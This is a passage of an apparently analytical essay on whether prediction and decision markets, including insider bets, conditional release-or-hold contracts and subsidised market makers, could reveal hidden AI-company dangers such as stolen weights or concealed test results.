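| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release slips past a stated date | 80% | 30% | 35 cents | 23% |
| Regulator issues a safety notice | 30% | 1% | 4 cents | 77% |
| Company admits the problem | 10% | 0% | 1 cent | 100% |

An insider who knows of the problem is most likely to win by betting on the delay. But companies delay models for many ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so even a confirmed delay raises the chance of a hidden problem only from 10% to 23%. An admission removes all doubt, but an insider who bets on one loses nine times in ten. The regulator's notice is the best compromise here, provided the regulator has some way of finding out about the problem.

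OpenAI's staff knew of the 2023 break-in about fifteen months before the public did. If an exchange had listed an admission contract such as "Will OpenAI confirm a security breach by the end of 2023?", employees who bought "Yes" would have lost their whole stake, even though they were right about the breach. A contract with a later deadline that also counted reports in major newspapers would have paid them.

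The price of such a contract combines the chance of a breach with the chance that the breach becomes public. If traders think a breach has a 40% chance of happening and would become public a quarter of the time, "Yes" is worth 10 cents. It is worth the same if they think a breach has a 10% chance and would certainly become public. A contract on a company with a reputation for secrecy would therefore trade at a lower price than one on an open company with the same security. Where the law requires companies to publish incidents, the price would be a better guide to the risk of a breach.

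### Who decides that AI caused it

Someone must rule on what caused a serious incident before a contract on it can be settled. *The curve of AI death* proposes Manifold markets on whether deaths caused by AI will exceed various thresholds. It suggests that AI disasters, like plagues and wars, may follow a power law, in which larger disasters become rarer at a steady rate. If each tenfold rise in deaths halved the probability, a 40% price for 100 deaths would imply 2.5% for a million. People could then use prices for smaller disasters to estimate the risk of one too large to bet on.

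That inference depends on AI disasters getting worse gradually. Some people who fear AI expect a few small accidents and then sudden extinction, in which case the prices for small disasters would be a poor guide to the risk of the largest. The post finds that view not credible, but it can test the view only against the pattern of other kinds of disasters, because it has no record of AI disasters.

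A reader asked whether the markets would count a pandemic that killed more than ten million people after a laboratory used AI to design the pathogen. The post leaves this undecided. An obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff or a poor safety record would count against calling it an AI disaster, while evidence that the pathogen was so infectious or deadly because of AI would count in favour. These considerations are sensible, but a trader can't predict how they would be weighed, and so could know exactly what happened in the laboratory and still lose.

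Real-money markets still need people to judge outcomes. Each Polymarket contract has a written rule, and once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes a ruling through UMA, a blockchain-based settlement system. Anyone can dispute the proposal for a limited time, and if someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote. These voters might be able to settle whether a missile landed, but they have no special ability to decide whether a model's advice caused an explosion at a chemical plant.

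Contracts on simple events can be settled reliably. Fan and colleagues took geopolitical contracts that a single news report could settle, such as those on military strikes, and found the first report that met each contract's rule. Rulings based on those reports matched Polymarket's own in 98% of cases. Contracts on a proxy that one document can settle, such as a regulator's published notice, should be about as reliable to settle.

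A contract that is easy to settle may still not give an early signal. In the same study, prices a day before the first report had correctly predicted only 56% of the 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 scheduled central bank decisions. Most AI incidents would also be unscheduled.

An exchange could avoid ruling on causes by tying the contract to an official finding, such as an accident investigator's report that names an AI system as a cause. But an investigation can take years, so traders could again face a long wait, and the price would partly reflect guesses about the investigator. The exchange could instead ignore the cause and ask only whether a cyberattack will do more than $1 billion of damage. That contract would be easier to settle, but its price would also reflect the risk of attacks that had nothing to do with AI.

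### Dangers that nobody has listed

Exchanges can list contracts only on events that somebody has thought of. The Sentinel essay warns against relying too much on a named list of threats. Its author, a professional forecaster, hadn't considered a revolt before the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow in 2023. The essay adds that naming a threat can make it less likely to happen. If governments prepare for AI-designed weapons, for example, an attacker may choose something else.

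This is a serious limit on informed betting, because an insider's knowledge is most valuable when outsiders haven't imagined the danger. A broad contract might help, such as one on any AI incident that kills more than 100 people by the end of 2027. But an engineer who finds a strange fault in one company's model has learned little about the overall chance of such an incident. If her discovery raises it from 5% to 7%, she expects to make only 2 cents a share, and other people couldn't tell from the price which company or fault was behind the change. A narrow contract would pay her better, but only if someone had already written it.

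### What was on offer in late 2026

The contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October 2026 came closest to covering a danger, among the AI contracts that drew attention that month. Polymarket traders put the chance at 40% on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), which gives no trading volume. The outlet treated a pause as a threat to companies that sell chips and data centres. A pause could follow an alarming discovery, political pressure or a decision to strengthen security, and the price didn't show which of these traders expected. The contract's wording also matters, because a company might postpone one large training run while continuing smaller ones.

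Other contracts concerned financial outcomes. On the same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported the odds of a financial collapse in the AI industry. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had drawn $319,365 in trades before the company's stock-market listing. Traders gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion the highest odds, about 66%. By comparison, traders had bet $2 million on the release date of a single Google model the year before.

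The Sentinel essay suggests creating 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. It also cites about $5 million of trading on whether JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election, a contract on which Polymarket pays interest. Traders will evidently put money into a contract that takes years to settle if they care about the result and earn interest while they wait.

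None of these contracts would pay out on stolen weights or a concealed test result. In October 2026, an Anthropic engineer who knew of such a problem could have bought "Yes" on the training pause contract, if the rules had let her. She would have been betting on her executives' reaction to the problem, and would have lost if they had kept training.

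## Decision markets on releasing or pausing an AI system

The training pause contract let people bet on what Anthropic would do, but its price couldn't show whether a pause would make anyone safer, which is what a company or regulator most needs to know. A decision market lets them find out by comparing the prices of two conditional contracts on the same outcome, one for each choice.

Robin Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996. As he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, it combined the older ideas that speculative markets pool information well and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He calls it "futarchy" when a government or other organisation runs itself this way. In his plan for a whole country, elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and traders would bet on which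 policies would raise it.

### One bet, two contracts

Suppose an AI company has finished a model and must either release it now or hold it back for a year. An exchange lists two contracts, each of which pays out if the model contributes to an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage within that year. The exchange cancels the first contract if the company holds the model back, and the second if the company releases it. Holding the model back also carries some risk, because staff will use it internally and someone might steal it.

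"Yes" costs 4 cents in the release contract and 1 cent in the hold contract. An engineer who thinks a release has more than a 4% chance of leading to such an incident buys 1,000 "Yes" shares in the release contract for $40. If the company holds the model back, the exchange returns her $40, whatever happens afterwards. If the company releases it, she collects $1,000 if there is an incident and loses her $40 if there isn't. Because she is betting only on what follows a release, she doesn't have to predict whether her executives will release the model, as someone betting on a pause would.

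Releasing a model will nearly always be riskier than holding it back, so a company that always chose the lower price would almost never release one. To allow for the benefits of release, it could set a margin, such as releasing the model only if the release contract costs at most 1 cent more than the hold contract. If the release contract cost 4 cents and the hold contract 1 cent, the company would hold the model back.

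### A riskier choice at a lower price

A conditional price estimates how often harm occurs when the company chooses to release. The company needs a causal estimate of how likely harm would be if it released this particular model. The two can differ widely when the company bases its choice on something that traders don't know.

Suppose dangerous-capability tests come out clean half the time and alarming the other half, with these risks of a $1 billion incident:

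| Test result | Risk if released | Risk if held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1% | 0.5% |
| Alarming | 10% | 3% |
| Average | 5.5% | 1.75% |

The company releases a model only after clean tests. Traders know this rule but not the results. The release contract will count only if the tests were clean, so they price it at 1 cent. The hold contract will count only if the tests were alarming, so they price it at 3 cents. Release therefore looks three times safer than holding back, although it is twice as risky after clean tests and more than three times as risky after alarming ones.

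Under its own rule, the company causes an incident 2% of the time. If a new chief executive followed the prices and released every model, the rate would rise to 5.5%.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has pressed this objection since 2022. *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares conditional markets to observational studies, which record what people did without assigning them to do it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin does little.

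Hanson accepts that the problem exists and calls it decision selection bias. His Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a board that may dismiss its chief executive, where conditional share prices are higher if the executive stays, even though dismissal would be better. Hanson deliberately chose a worst case and says such reversals are rare in the other cases he plotted. A model release is close to the worst case, though, because the company runs its tests in order to decide whether to release.

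### Letting the prices decide

One answer is for the company to commit to following the prices. If it ignores its own tests and no trader knows the results, a release is no longer a sign of clean tests. Traders then price the contracts at their average values, 5.5 and 1.75 cents, and the company holds back the model, which is the right decision without test results.

The difficulty returns if traders expect news before the decision. Dynomight imagined a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. If someone will reveal the truth about coin B before trading ends, a bet on it is nearly risk-free. If the coin always lands heads, the bet pays.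 If it always lands tails, its price collapses and the bettor gets a refund.

Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, coin B rose to about 90%, though everyone knew coin A was the better bet. Bailey revealed coin B's nature before the market closed, and the prices then became accurate.

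In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the early prices were badly biased, and attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes fixing and announcing the time of the decision, and using only prices from a short period just before it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the company can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option.

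This suits AI releases fairly well, since a company that holds back a model often decides again the next month. But the company must ignore anything it learns after reading the prices. No responsible company would release a model if a tester found something alarming the next morning, and traders know that. They would therefore price the release contract assuming that no bad news arrives late, so a sensible safety veto brings back some of the bias.

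*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects Hanson's remedies and argues that traders can create the bias by themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that people approve such extravagance only in good times, they will expect high national welfare whenever the bull is approved, and their bets will get it built. Traders might similarly treat any release as a sign that a model is safe, but a release can be such a sign only if some of the people setting the price know something about the model. The essay also accepts that prices come closer to causal estimates when traders are well informed.

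### What insiders can add

In a 2006 paper, Hanson recommended letting people who know what the decision-maker knows bet in decision markets. The current rules of the exchanges and AI companies bar these people from betting. If testers can't trade and the company bases its decision on their results, nobody can correct the misleading prices of 1 and 3 cents.

Permission alone isn't enough, however. Suppose the tests were alarming and an engineer knows it. The release contract costs 1 cent and would be worth 10 cents to her if the company released the model. But if the company is certain not to release it, the exchange will refund her stake and she will gain nothing. If the tests were clean, she knows the hold contract is overpriced at 3 cents, but that contract will be cancelled if the company is certain to release. So when the company's choice depends entirely on what insiders know, they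 can't profit from correcting the mispriced contract.

Her bet becomes worthwhile if there is some chance that the company will break its rule. If she suspects that executives will release the model despite the alarming tests, perhaps to beat a competitor, she can buy the release contract at 1 cent and keep buying as the price rises towards 10. If they don't release it, she gets her money back. A jump in the release price would then warn outsiders that someone thinks the company may release a dangerous model. For this purpose, a conditional contract is better than an ordinary one, which would pay her only if the company released the model and harm followed. With an ordinary contract, she would lose her stake if the company held back.

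The bias therefore arises when only the decision-maker has this information, and sharing it with traders can remove the bias if both choices remain possible. Publishing the test results would be a more direct way to do this. Insiders would then add only their judgement of what the results mean, which may still be useful.

### Deciding at random

Random decisions break the link between the test results and the choice, as they do in a medical trial. The trouble is how many a company would need. Suppose it flips a coin in a share ε of its decisions and otherwise follows its tests. Half the flips lead to a release, so a share ε/2 of released models have alarming tests, and the same share of held models have clean ones. In cents, the prices become:

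release = 1 + 4.5ε

hold = 3 − 1.25ε

If the company decides 5% of cases by coin flip, the release contract costs about 1.2 cents and the hold contract about 2.9, so releasing still looks much safer. Holding looks safer only if the company decides more than about 35% of cases by coin flip. Even at 5%, the company would release a model with alarming test results about once in every 80 decisions.

The exchange could instead pay out only when a coin flip made the decision, and cancel both contracts otherwise. The prices would then be the correct averages. But *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers a case where decision-makers follow such prices 80% of the time and coin flips settle only 1% of markets. A contractor seeking government work could then profitably risk up to about 160 times the value of that work to keep the market price high, because its losing bets would almost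 never be settled. Honest traders would be just as unlikely to collect their winnings.

Hanson's cheaper suggestion is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise accept. For an AI company, that means holding back one in twenty of the models it was about to release, which costs money but endangers nobody. On its own this barely helps, lowering the hold price from 3 cents to about 2.9. It works much better when insiders also trade. After clean tests, an insider would know that the hold contract was worth half a cent and had a small chance of counting, so she would have a reason to sell it. If enough insiders did so, the release price would be 1 cent and the hold price half a cent, which is the correct comparison for a model the company is considering releasing.

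She has little reason to sell, though. Selling at 3 cents a contract worth half a cent earns her 2.5 cents if the contract counts, which happens one time in twenty, so she expects to make an eighth of a cent and has to lock up 97 cents to do it. Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this mathematically in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by dividing each payment by the probability of the choice that led to it. If the company holds the model back with a 5% probability, bets on the hold contract pay 20 times as much when they count. On average, traders earn the same from an accurate forecast whichever option the company takes, so they have no reason to influence the choice.

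Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can guarantee honest forecasts unless every option has some chance of being chosen. In this example, the company would sometimes have to release models with alarming test results. As the probability of an option shrinks, the sponsor's worst possible loss grows without limit. Traders would also have to accept payments that vary with the odds or make large deposits. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that traders don't need to know how the company chooses, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen. That trust is hard to earn. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". A promise to risk releasing the more dangerous model would be even less believable, and the company should not keep it.

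### A trader who profits from the worse choice

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a trader who knows everything and has no stake in the decision itself can profit by steering a decision market to the worse option. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still cite this result as a reason it is hard to make real decisions with such markets.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this kind of manipulation with a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70% and that B's price is correct. If she only corrects A's price, the manager hires B, the exchange cancels the bets on A, and she earns nothing. If she also sells B's contract until its price is below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from her correction. Pushing down B's price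 costs her nothing because the exchange cancels the bets on B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* states two conditions for this, that some of the markets must end up void and that prices must influence which ones.

The same trick works with an AI model. Suppose the company follows the prices with its 1-cent margin, and the contracts trade at 5.5 cents for release and 1.75 cents for holding back. An insider knows that the tests were alarming, so the contracts are really worth 10 and 3 cents. If she trades honestly, she raises both prices to those values and the company holds the model back. The exchange refunds her release bets, and she earns about 0.6 cents a share on the hold contract, because she paid an average of about 2.4 cents for shares worth 3.

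She could instead buy the release contract only until its price reached 7.5 cents, then buy the hold contract until its price reached 7 cents. The gap would be half a cent, so the company would release the model. The exchange would refund her bets on the hold contract, and her release shares, which cost about 6.5 cents on average, would be worth 10. She would expect to make 3.5 cents a share, nearly six times as much, because the company had released a model she knew was dangerous.

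Other traders can spoil this plan. Anyone who thinks 7 cents is too much for the hold contract can sell it, which lowers the price, makes the company hold the model back and earns the seller a profit. The insider therefore needs to trade last or face no one who knows enough to contradict her. Staff at an AI company may often be in that position. This danger differs from ordinary price manipulation because she profits from the trading itself and needs no outside reason to mislead anyone.

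### Decision markets in use

Early trials were small or only advisory. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on the parties' vote shares conditional on who became the Republican presidential nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) argues that Republicans could have used those prices to judge Bob Dole as a candidate. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether customers would be interested in possible car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests this was selection bias, since traders may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. The essay calls this limited evidence, and Ford may simply have cancelled some of the contracts because it never showed those features to customers.

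In a lighter test after the coin market, Manifold traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move in advance. They bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and it played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3, but it would win such a match about half the time by luck.

A few organisations that run on blockchains have gone further and tried letting traders make decisions that members normally make by voting in proportion to the tokens they hold. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, let a play-money market and its usual grants council each choose five of 22 projects for grants of 100,000 tokens. The aim was to increase the value of assets deposited in projects on its network. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades,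 after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's five projects than in the council's.

That isn't a strong result for the market. The difference came mainly from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of being selected. The market's favourite was forecast to grow by $59 million but did not grow. Traders expected about $239 million of total growth from their five projects, while a commenter on the report put the actual figure at about $31 million. Someone from the council's side replied that the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names and had left some of its votes blank. Optimism also records complaints from participants that teams could easily coordinate in favour of their own projects.

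Optimism then checked whether the grants had caused the growth by comparing projects just above and below the funding cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical prices, but only the fifth received a grant from the market. The grants seemed to help at first, but according to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for how fast each project had been growing beforehand. Traders had predicted each project's growth with a grant, but nobody had asked them to predict its growth without one. With only 22 projects, the analysis can't settle much, but its result is consistent with selection bias, meaning the market may have funded projects that were going to grow anyway.

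MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, decides proposals by the prices in real-money markets. For each proposal, people trade its token in a "pass" market, which counts if the proposal passes, and a "fail" market, which counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trading on the platform since its relaunch in May 2024. Sanctum, which also uses the platform, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, more than two much better-known blockchain organisations did in 2024, although some may have come in the hope of free tokens.

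Any three of six designated key-holders can remove or cancel MetaDAO proposals, according to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news and data company. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that this kind of check is unavoidable for now, because a proposer can raise the "pass" price without adding any value to the organisation. An AI company would presumably want its own gatekeepers for a release decision, and their power to veto would give traders another reason to treat a release as a sign of good news.

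Small changes in risk are another problem for these markets. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* suggests that they are useful only for decisions large enough to move the price of a token. In the example above, a release after clean tests raises the risk of a $1 billion incident from 0.5% to 1%. That increase would matter a great deal to the public, but it moves the price by only half a cent, and few people would tie up their money for a year to correct an error that small. After alarming tests, the gap is 7 cents, which is enough to reward traders if enough of them have money in the market.

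## Whether there would be enough money in the market

An insider can bet only if somebody takes the other side, and few people want to bet against someone who may already know the answer. Kyle's model avoids this problem by assuming that ordinary traders keep trading however much they lose. If they can leave, the insider may find nobody to bet against, and then the price will not reflect what she knows.

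### Why traders avoid insiders

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions a secret creates no trade. The traders must dislike risk, agree on what any piece of news would mean, and have already made every trade that suits them for other reasons, such as insurance. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable, meaning that they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. A trader who then learns a secret can't profit from it, because anyone who hears her offer will suspect she knows something that makes it a bad deal for them.

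Their example shows how the reasoning leads two traders, Ann and Ben, to give up a bet. The bet is for $1, and Ann wins if a certain event happens. One of five situations holds, and each trader has only partial information about which.

| Situation | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | Ann confuses it with | Ben confuses it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 2 | none |
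| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | none | 4 |

Suppose situation 3 holds. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3. Given what each knows, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so two naive traders would bet. But Ben would refuse in situation 1, where he knows he will probably lose. So if Ann couldn't tell 1 from 2 and Ben accepted, she would infer situation 2, where the odds are against her, and refuse. Ben can work this out, so if Ann accepts, he knows it is situation 3, where the bet is even. Ann reaches the same conclusion by thinking about situations 4 and 5. Since both dislike risk, neither bets.

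The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

People do trade, so some of the conditions must fail in practice. Many traders enjoy gambling or overrate their own judgement, and elections and sport attract plenty of them. Others are hedgers, who trade to protect themselves against a loss. *Building the truth machine*, an essay by Andy Hall of Stanford, reports that political prediction markets have almost no hedgers. Hall thinks attracting them could transform these markets. A reader of the essay replies that hedgers want a payout that grows with their loss, which a yes-or-no contract can't give. An insurer worried about stolen model weights might buy one anyway, for lack of anything better, but there are few such insurers.

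*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market in which some ordinary traders remain. A market maker sells at an ask price and buys at a lower bid price, and the gap between them is the spread. The maker can't recognise an insider, but it knows that a customer who wants to buy is a little more likely to have good news. To break even, it sets the ask at what the contract is worth on average when the next customer is a buyer.

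Take the stolen-weights contract, worth 8 cents on public information. Suppose that 20% of customers are insiders who know how it will settle, and that the rest buy or sell at random. If a company is going to confirm a theft, 60% of customers will be buyers: all of the insiders and half of the others. If not, 40% will be. The ask price is therefore

0.08 × 0.6 / (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.4) ≈ 11.5 cents

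| Insiders among customers | Bid | Ask | Spread, to the nearest cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 cents | 8.0 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 6.6 cents | 9.6 cents | 3 |
| 20% | 5.5 cents | 11.5 cents | 6 |
| 30% | 4.5 cents | 13.9 cents | 9 |
| 50% | 2.8 cents | 20.7 cents | 18 |

The spread grows roughly in proportion to the share of insiders. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives exact proportionality from a few basic assumptions about how market makers behave.

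The table assumes that ordinary traders accept any price. Suppose instead that half of them would buy at 8 cents, fewer as the ask rises, and none at 16 cents. Then no ask price lets the market maker break even once insiders exceed about 12% of customers, because raising the ask drives away ordinary traders, whose losses pay for the insiders' gains. Glosten and Milgrom give a similar example, with a share worth either $1 or $11, in which selling has stopped by the time insiders make up 30% of customers.

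A market that closes this way tends to stay closed. Insiders can't trade, so the price doesn't reflect what they know, and the market maker has no reason to return until the news comes out some other way. This is a bad way for a warning system to fail, because trading stops when somebody knows something.

If trading continues, though, insiders make the price accurate faster. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, doubling their share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread but cuts the time the price takes to reflect their information to about a quarter. A small group of insiders may therefore be better than none or many. But if an exchange announced that AI staff were welcome to bet on AI incidents, market makers would expect many insiders. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), the major platforms now rely on order books, which are lists of offers that traders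 post themselves. Makers who expect to lose on such an exchange can withdraw their offers.

### A market maker that can afford to lose

Glosten and Milgrom's market closes because the maker has to break even. A sponsor can remove that condition by paying the losses of an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The best-known design comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The program counts the contracts it has sold on each outcome, *q*, and calculates

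C = b · ln(Σ exp(q/b))

The sum covers both outcomes, "Yes" and "No". A trader pays the amount her purchase adds to C. The price of the next "Yes" contract is exp(q/b) for "Yes" divided by the sum of exp(q/b) over both outcomes, so it rises with each "Yes" purchase. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much trading it takes to move the price.

Suppose the sponsor sets *b* at $10,000 and opens a contract at 2 cents, and an insider believes the event has a 20% chance. She buys until the price reaches 20 cents. The number of contracts this takes depends on how far she moves the odds:

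10,000 × ln((0.20/0.80) / (0.02/0.98)) ≈ 25,055 contracts

They cost her 10,000 × ln(0.98/0.80), or about $2,029, an average of 8 cents each. She expects them to pay $5,011, a fifth of $25,055, so her expected gain is $2,982.

A general formula gives the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a belief *p* and a price *r*, it is

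D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Here D is about 0.298. An insider's expected gain is always *b* × D, so *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, describes *b* as the price the sponsor pays per unit of information.

On that view, the subsidy pays much less for discovering a danger than for disclosing one. Suppose one safety test in ten gives an alarming result, which would raise the chance of the event to 20%, while a clean result would lower it to almost zero. Before running the test, a tester can expect to earn only about $480 from betting on the result.

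This insider moves the price all the way to her own estimate, while the lone insider in Kyle's model moves it only halfway. Kyle's insider pays the final price for her whole order, but Hanson's program charges the price at each step, so every contract below her estimate of 20 cents is worth buying. A colleague with the same estimate who arrives later earns nothing, so each has a reason to trade quickly.

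The sponsor can lose at most 10,000 × ln(1/0.02), or $39,120, which happens if the event occurs and traders have pushed the price to $1. If the event doesn't occur, the sponsor loses at most about $200. Hanson shows that a sponsor whose opening price is right can expect to lose no more than *b* times the entropy, a measure of the outcome's initial uncertainty. Here, that limit is about $980.

Only part of the money pays for early information. If the event happens, the insider makes $23,026 in profit. The remaining $16,094 goes to whoever pushes the price from 20 cents to $1, who may be the first person to read the news. If no insider bets, that reader can collect the whole $39,120 without having warned anyone. The LessWrong post suggests lowering *b* once the key information is public, but in this case the sponsor would have to do so before traders react to a headline.

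Hanson's rule also lets a sponsor cover many dangers cheaply. Once the sponsor has funded a set of separate questions, people can bet on any combination of them, such as a theft and a delayed release, without raising the sponsor's maximum expected cost. A bet on a theft given a release does not change the estimated chance of a release. But the calculations can become unmanageable as the number of combinations grows.

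### What an employee would need

An expected gain of $2,982 is small next to what an AI company employee would risk. Suppose dismissal would cost her $1 million in future pay and unvested shares. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that her employer will catch and dismiss her, her expected loss from dismissal is $50,000. The table shows how large *b* must be for her to break even on the same bet, which moves the price from 2 cents to 20.

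| Chance of dismissal | Average cost to her | *b* needed | Her stake | Sponsor's worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $10,000 | $34,000 | $6,800 | $131,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $168,000 | $34,000 | $656,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $671,000 | $136,000 | $2.6 million |

All of these figures are proportional to what she stands to lose. A sponsor would therefore probably need a *b* in the hundreds of thousands of dollars to tempt a well-paid engineer who fears for her job. At a *b* of $168,000, the sponsor would have to set aside $656,000, although it should expect to lose at most about $16,000 if its opening price of 2 cents is right.

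A good average return is not enough for the engineer, because she believes she has an 80% chance of losing her $34,000 stake. She may also have to wait years for the contract to settle. Owning her company's shares could make the bet more attractive. If she has $1 million of them and expects news of a theft to cut their value by 10%, the contract's payout would help offset a $100,000 loss. But her bet may cause that loss if it draws attention to the theft.

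The subsidy can be smaller when outsiders already consider the event more likely. If the stolen-weights contract opened at 8 cents and she put the chance at 60%, a *b* of about $57,000 would cover the $50,000 cost, and the sponsor's worst loss would be $144,000. Markets on dangers that outsiders have dismissed, where a warning would surprise people most, therefore need more money than markets on dangers they consider plausible.

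Her employer could reduce the cost far more than a sponsor could. If the company promised not to punish her for betting, she would no longer need compensation for that risk, and a *b* of $10,000 might be enough.

### Who would pay

Besides launch dates, the AI contracts that attract money are often about which company is ahead. In January 2026, Polymarket's contracts on which company would have the best model at the end of the month drew $29 million in trades, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*. About $7.5 million of that was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, whose contract stood at 0.0%. The equivalent markets for November had drawn about $1.95 million on Kalshi and Polymarket combined by the 24th, according to DeFi Rate, a site that follows prediction markets. In March, PredictMarketCap, which compares the exchanges, listed $1.8 million of trading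 on whether the AI industry would have a downturn by the end of the year.

Total trading can overstate how much money is in a market, because the same few dollars may change hands many times. Hall and Elliot Paschal instead estimated how much it would cost to move a contract's price by 5 cents. By that measure, news outlets could safely report prices from only 1.3% of the political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, because prices in the rest were too cheap to move. The gap between the prices for buying and selling a contract was typically more than 20% of the contract's price.

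The 2025 LessWrong plan for ten AI markets would have paid people to post offers so that traders could place larger bets. It argued that the most profitable traders ignore a market where they can bet only a little, even if they suspect that the price is wrong. The $55,000 budget came to $30 per market per day for six months, and the plan predicted diminishing returns above that rate. At the time, Polymarket was paying $5 a day for offers on a contract about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about $17,000 a day across the whole site.

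The author also warned that rewards work badly when prices jump, because people who post offers lose money to faster traders. This seemed unlikely to matter for most AI forecasts, which change slowly, but it would matter a great deal for a contract on a hidden danger. An insider who bought 10,000 stolen-weights contracts at 8 cents, believing them worth 60, would expect to take $5,200 from the people selling to her, nearly as much as the roughly $5,500 in rewards for one market over six months. Even if a sponsor put the whole $55,000 behind a single logarithmic market opening at 2 cents, *b* could be only about $14,000, and the insider in the example above would expect to gain roughly $4,200.

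In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) describe two ways a sponsor could start a market. The sponsor can offer to both buy and sell, and bear the losses, or it can deposit money that the exchange pays to other people for narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices and offering to trade larger amounts. They prefer the second, which Polymarket already allows. They reason that traders avoid a market with little trading, which keeps trading low, and that early payments could break this cycle, after which the market might sustain itself.

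Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh suggest contracts on official employment figures, which meet most of their four tests for a workable contract. But AI company staff have no special knowledge of those figures, and the events they do know about, such as a break-in at one company, tend to fail the tests for stable data and resistance to rigging.

An AI company might be willing to fund employment forecasts, as proposed, but it has little reason to pay its own staff to reveal its security failures. Philanthropists or a government would be more plausible sponsors of markets on those failures. Hall suggests that the exchanges could use their sports revenue to fund socially useful markets.

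Nobody knows how much money would be enough. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh say so, and want to run experiments to find out. The Sentinel essay's figure of $1 million per question is at least in the range that the engineer's example requires.

### Whether money makes prices more accurate

The evidence does not clearly support the common view, stated in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?*, that more bettors make a market more accurate. The best test of a subsidised market maker comes from a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets on the same 147 questions, one using an order book and the other using Hanson's rule with a fixed *b*.

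The Brier score measures forecasting accuracy, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Hanson's market scored 0.211, 14% better than the order book's 0.245. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened, conditions that a market on an obscure AI danger would face. The link with the number of traders was weak, though, and the forecasters worked mainly from public information. In the following season, a market of 122 top forecasters beat one of 404 ordinary forecasters by 20%, so who trades may matter more than how the market works.

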